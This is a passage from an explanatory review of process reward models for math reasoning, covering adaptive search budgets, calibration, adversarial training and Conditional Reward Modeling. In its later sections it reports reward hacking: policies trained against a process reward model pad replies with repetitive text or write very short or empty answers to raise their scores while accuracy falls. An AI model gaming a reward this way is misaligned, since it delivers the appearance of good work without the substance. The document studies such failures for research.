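To continue, the search picks the rival with the highest upper bound and looks for its first step whose score is low after allowing for uncertainty. If there is none, it picks the most uncertain step. The policy then writes new continuations from the text before the chosen step.

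With a limit of 16 solutions, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate. This gain depended on stopping early. When the search always ran to the limit, it was never more accurate than ordinary best-of-16 and usually slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that extra candidates can mislead an imperfect scorer.

### Recalibrating an existing PRM

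Developers can also correct a PRM after training it. Park and colleagues found that PRM scores usually exceed rollout success rates, so they replace the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. If the 10% quantile is 0.30, the true success rate should be below 0.30 in a tenth of similar cases.

Ranking solutions doesn't require calibrated scores, but setting a budget does. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed to get at least one success with probability C is

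N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

To have a 99% chance of at least one right answer, a policy that succeeds on 80% of attempts needs three attempts, but one that succeeds on 20% needs 21. If a PRM estimates the success rate at 80% when it is really 20%, the search will stop after three attempts, with only a 49% chance of having found a right answer. Park and colleagues therefore use a low quantile instead of the average prediction. This calculation also assumes that the PRM will identify a right answer when the policy produces one.

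In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) try to remove two drawbacks of quantile regression. Developers have to choose the quantile levels before training, and the predictions can cross, so that the 70% quantile comes out lower than the 60% one. The paper's alternative, *conditional optimal transport*, learns to map the distribution of PRM scores onto the distribution of success rates while moving the scores as little as possible overall. For single numbers, this mapping preserves their order, so the quantiles cannot cross and the model can predict a quantile at any level.

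For PRMs that already ranked prefixes reliably, optimal transport produced better-calibrated scores than either the original PRM or quantile regression. It also generally improved accuracy over the uncalibrated PRM in best-of-N with adaptive budgets. In one comparison on AIME problems, using a policy trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, accuracy with quantile regression fell sharply when the budget relied on quantiles above 0.8, while accuracy with optimal transport declined more gradually.

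Recalibration comes closest to producing a sound value estimate, because it fits the scores to the success rates of a specified policy. It requires new rollouts from that policy, and more whenever training changes the policy. Good calibration alone isn't enough, because a PRM that gave every prefix the average success rate would also be well calibrated.

### Training against invented mistakes

PRMs that learn from a fixed set of solutions see only the mistakes in that set. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a second model, the generator, to keep inventing new ones. The generator rewrites a correct step from a reference solution so that it becomes wrong, and the PRM judges the result. Both models learn by reinforcement learning from these rewards:

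| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator's mistakes became subtler during training. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly worked out the chance of a 2 as 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took their plain average, 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

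A program labels the generator's steps by comparing their equations, numbers and units with the reference solution, so no human or language model has to judge them. This makes the labels cheap, but the program could mark a valid step as wrong because the step uses a different method from the reference solution.

The resulting PRM is meant to judge correctness better, and it agreed with human labels on part of PRM800K more often than the PRMs it was compared with. Juneja and colleagues also used it to guide four policies on five mathematics test sets. They report an average lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competing PRM, ReST-MCTS, which learns from labels produced by tree search, but the individual scores give an average lead of only about 2.3 points. One of the averages they print for ReST-MCTS is 72.6, although the five scores behind it average 79.9.

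Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS, and the PRM takes no more compute to run. It still missed some errors, especially theorems applied where their conditions do not hold. In one case, it accepted the use of the alternating series test on a series whose signs do not alternate from one term to the next. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced this kind of mistake. The generator and the PRM both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so they may have shared some blind spots.

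They also tested the PRM as a training reward. The table shows Gemma-3-12B's accuracy after reinforcement learning on the MATH problems with different rewards. JEEBench consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8 | 43.2 |
| Right final answers | 80.0 | 48.2 |
| ReST-MCTS PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8 | 58.6 |

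This is encouraging, but final accuracies do not show whether the policy would begin to exploit the PRM in a longer run. The generator's rewrites also differ from what a policy produces under training pressure, because the labeling program accepts only those that stay close to the original step and are at least half as long. The PRM is therefore trained on few, if any, of the empty replies and polite one-liners that ended several training runs in earlier experiments.

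### Tying step scores to the final outcome

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates the chance that each step ruins the solution. They define h(t) as the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still intact after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

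and the reward for step t is ln(1 − h(t)). Adding the rewards gives the logarithm of S for the whole solution.

With made-up values of h, the flamingo solution might look like this:

| Step | h | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 2 (double-counts the white birds) | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.05 |

The Qwen PRM's score returned to 1.00 at the end of this solution. Under CRM, S cannot rise after a mistake, so the final score still reflects the mistake in step 2.

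That also means S is closer to the probability that a prefix is still viable than to the prefix's value, which can rise as well as fall in the middle of a solution. A sound but hard route could keep S near 1 even if the policy usually failed to finish it. S also doesn't measure whether each step is correct, because training treats every solution with a right answer as intact throughout, even if the policy made a mistake and repaired it.

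CRM learns from the final answer, which determines whether S should end up high or low, and from a label that marks the step where a failed solution went wrong. Zhang and colleagues took both from the Math-Shepherd data, so CRM can inherit that dataset's rollout errors.

The second kind of label was essential. The next table shows best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 at different shares of failed solutions with this label.

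| Solutions with the error step labeled | Best-of-8 | Best-of-32 | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 57.2 | 55.0 |
| All | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary PRM, all step labels | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

Without these labels, CRM's choices got worse as it had more solutions to choose from. The rules of probability keep the scores consistent with each other, but they do not prevent the PRM from overrating bad solutions. With all the labels, CRM was slightly better than an ordinary PRM when choosing among 32 or 128 solutions, and slightly worse when choosing among eight.

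The gains were larger in beam search. With 100 samples and PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH500 was 64.1% with CRM and 60.1% with an ordinary PRM. CRM scores each step in a single pass, so it avoids the extra compute needed to generate written checks.

### Does CRM resist reward hacking?

Zhang and colleagues also used CRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on all six of their test sets, and on four of them, excluding the small 2024 and 2025 AIME sets. The minimum rule is the method from *Stop Summation*.

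| Reward | All six sets | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | 49.5 |
| Minimum rule | 42.2 | 53.4 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 56.2 |
| Right answers only | 43.7 | 53.8 |
| Minimum rule plus right answers | 46.7 | 58.4 |
| CRM plus right answers | 49.7 | 59.5 |

CRM alone did better than training on right answers alone, although its lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 2.4 when AIME is excluded. With the ordinary PRM, the score rose quickly while accuracy fell and replies became long and repetitive. In one reply, the policy set up a problem about an arithmetic sequence and then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms:" over and over. With CRM, accuracy held up and the replies did not become repetitive in this way.

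Part of the contrast arises because training added up the ordinary PRM's positive step scores, which rewards padding, whereas CRM's rewards are never above zero. To check whether this explained the result, Zhang and colleagues trained two more policies, one on the logarithms of the ordinary PRM's scores and one on CRM's scores without the logarithm, using 1 − h as the reward. Both policies soon exploited their rewards by writing very short replies, and both ended at 71.4% on MATH500, compared with 77.8% for standard CRM. CRM's resistance to exploitation therefore depends on using its scores together with its reward formula.

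The paper also cites the theorem that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee doesn't help in the runs with CRM alone, which had no check of the final answer, so a policy could still gain by finding solutions that CRM overrates. All these runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and in the *Stop Summation* experiments, training with the minimum rule looked healthy until about update 270. CRM could therefore fail with other policies or in longer runs.
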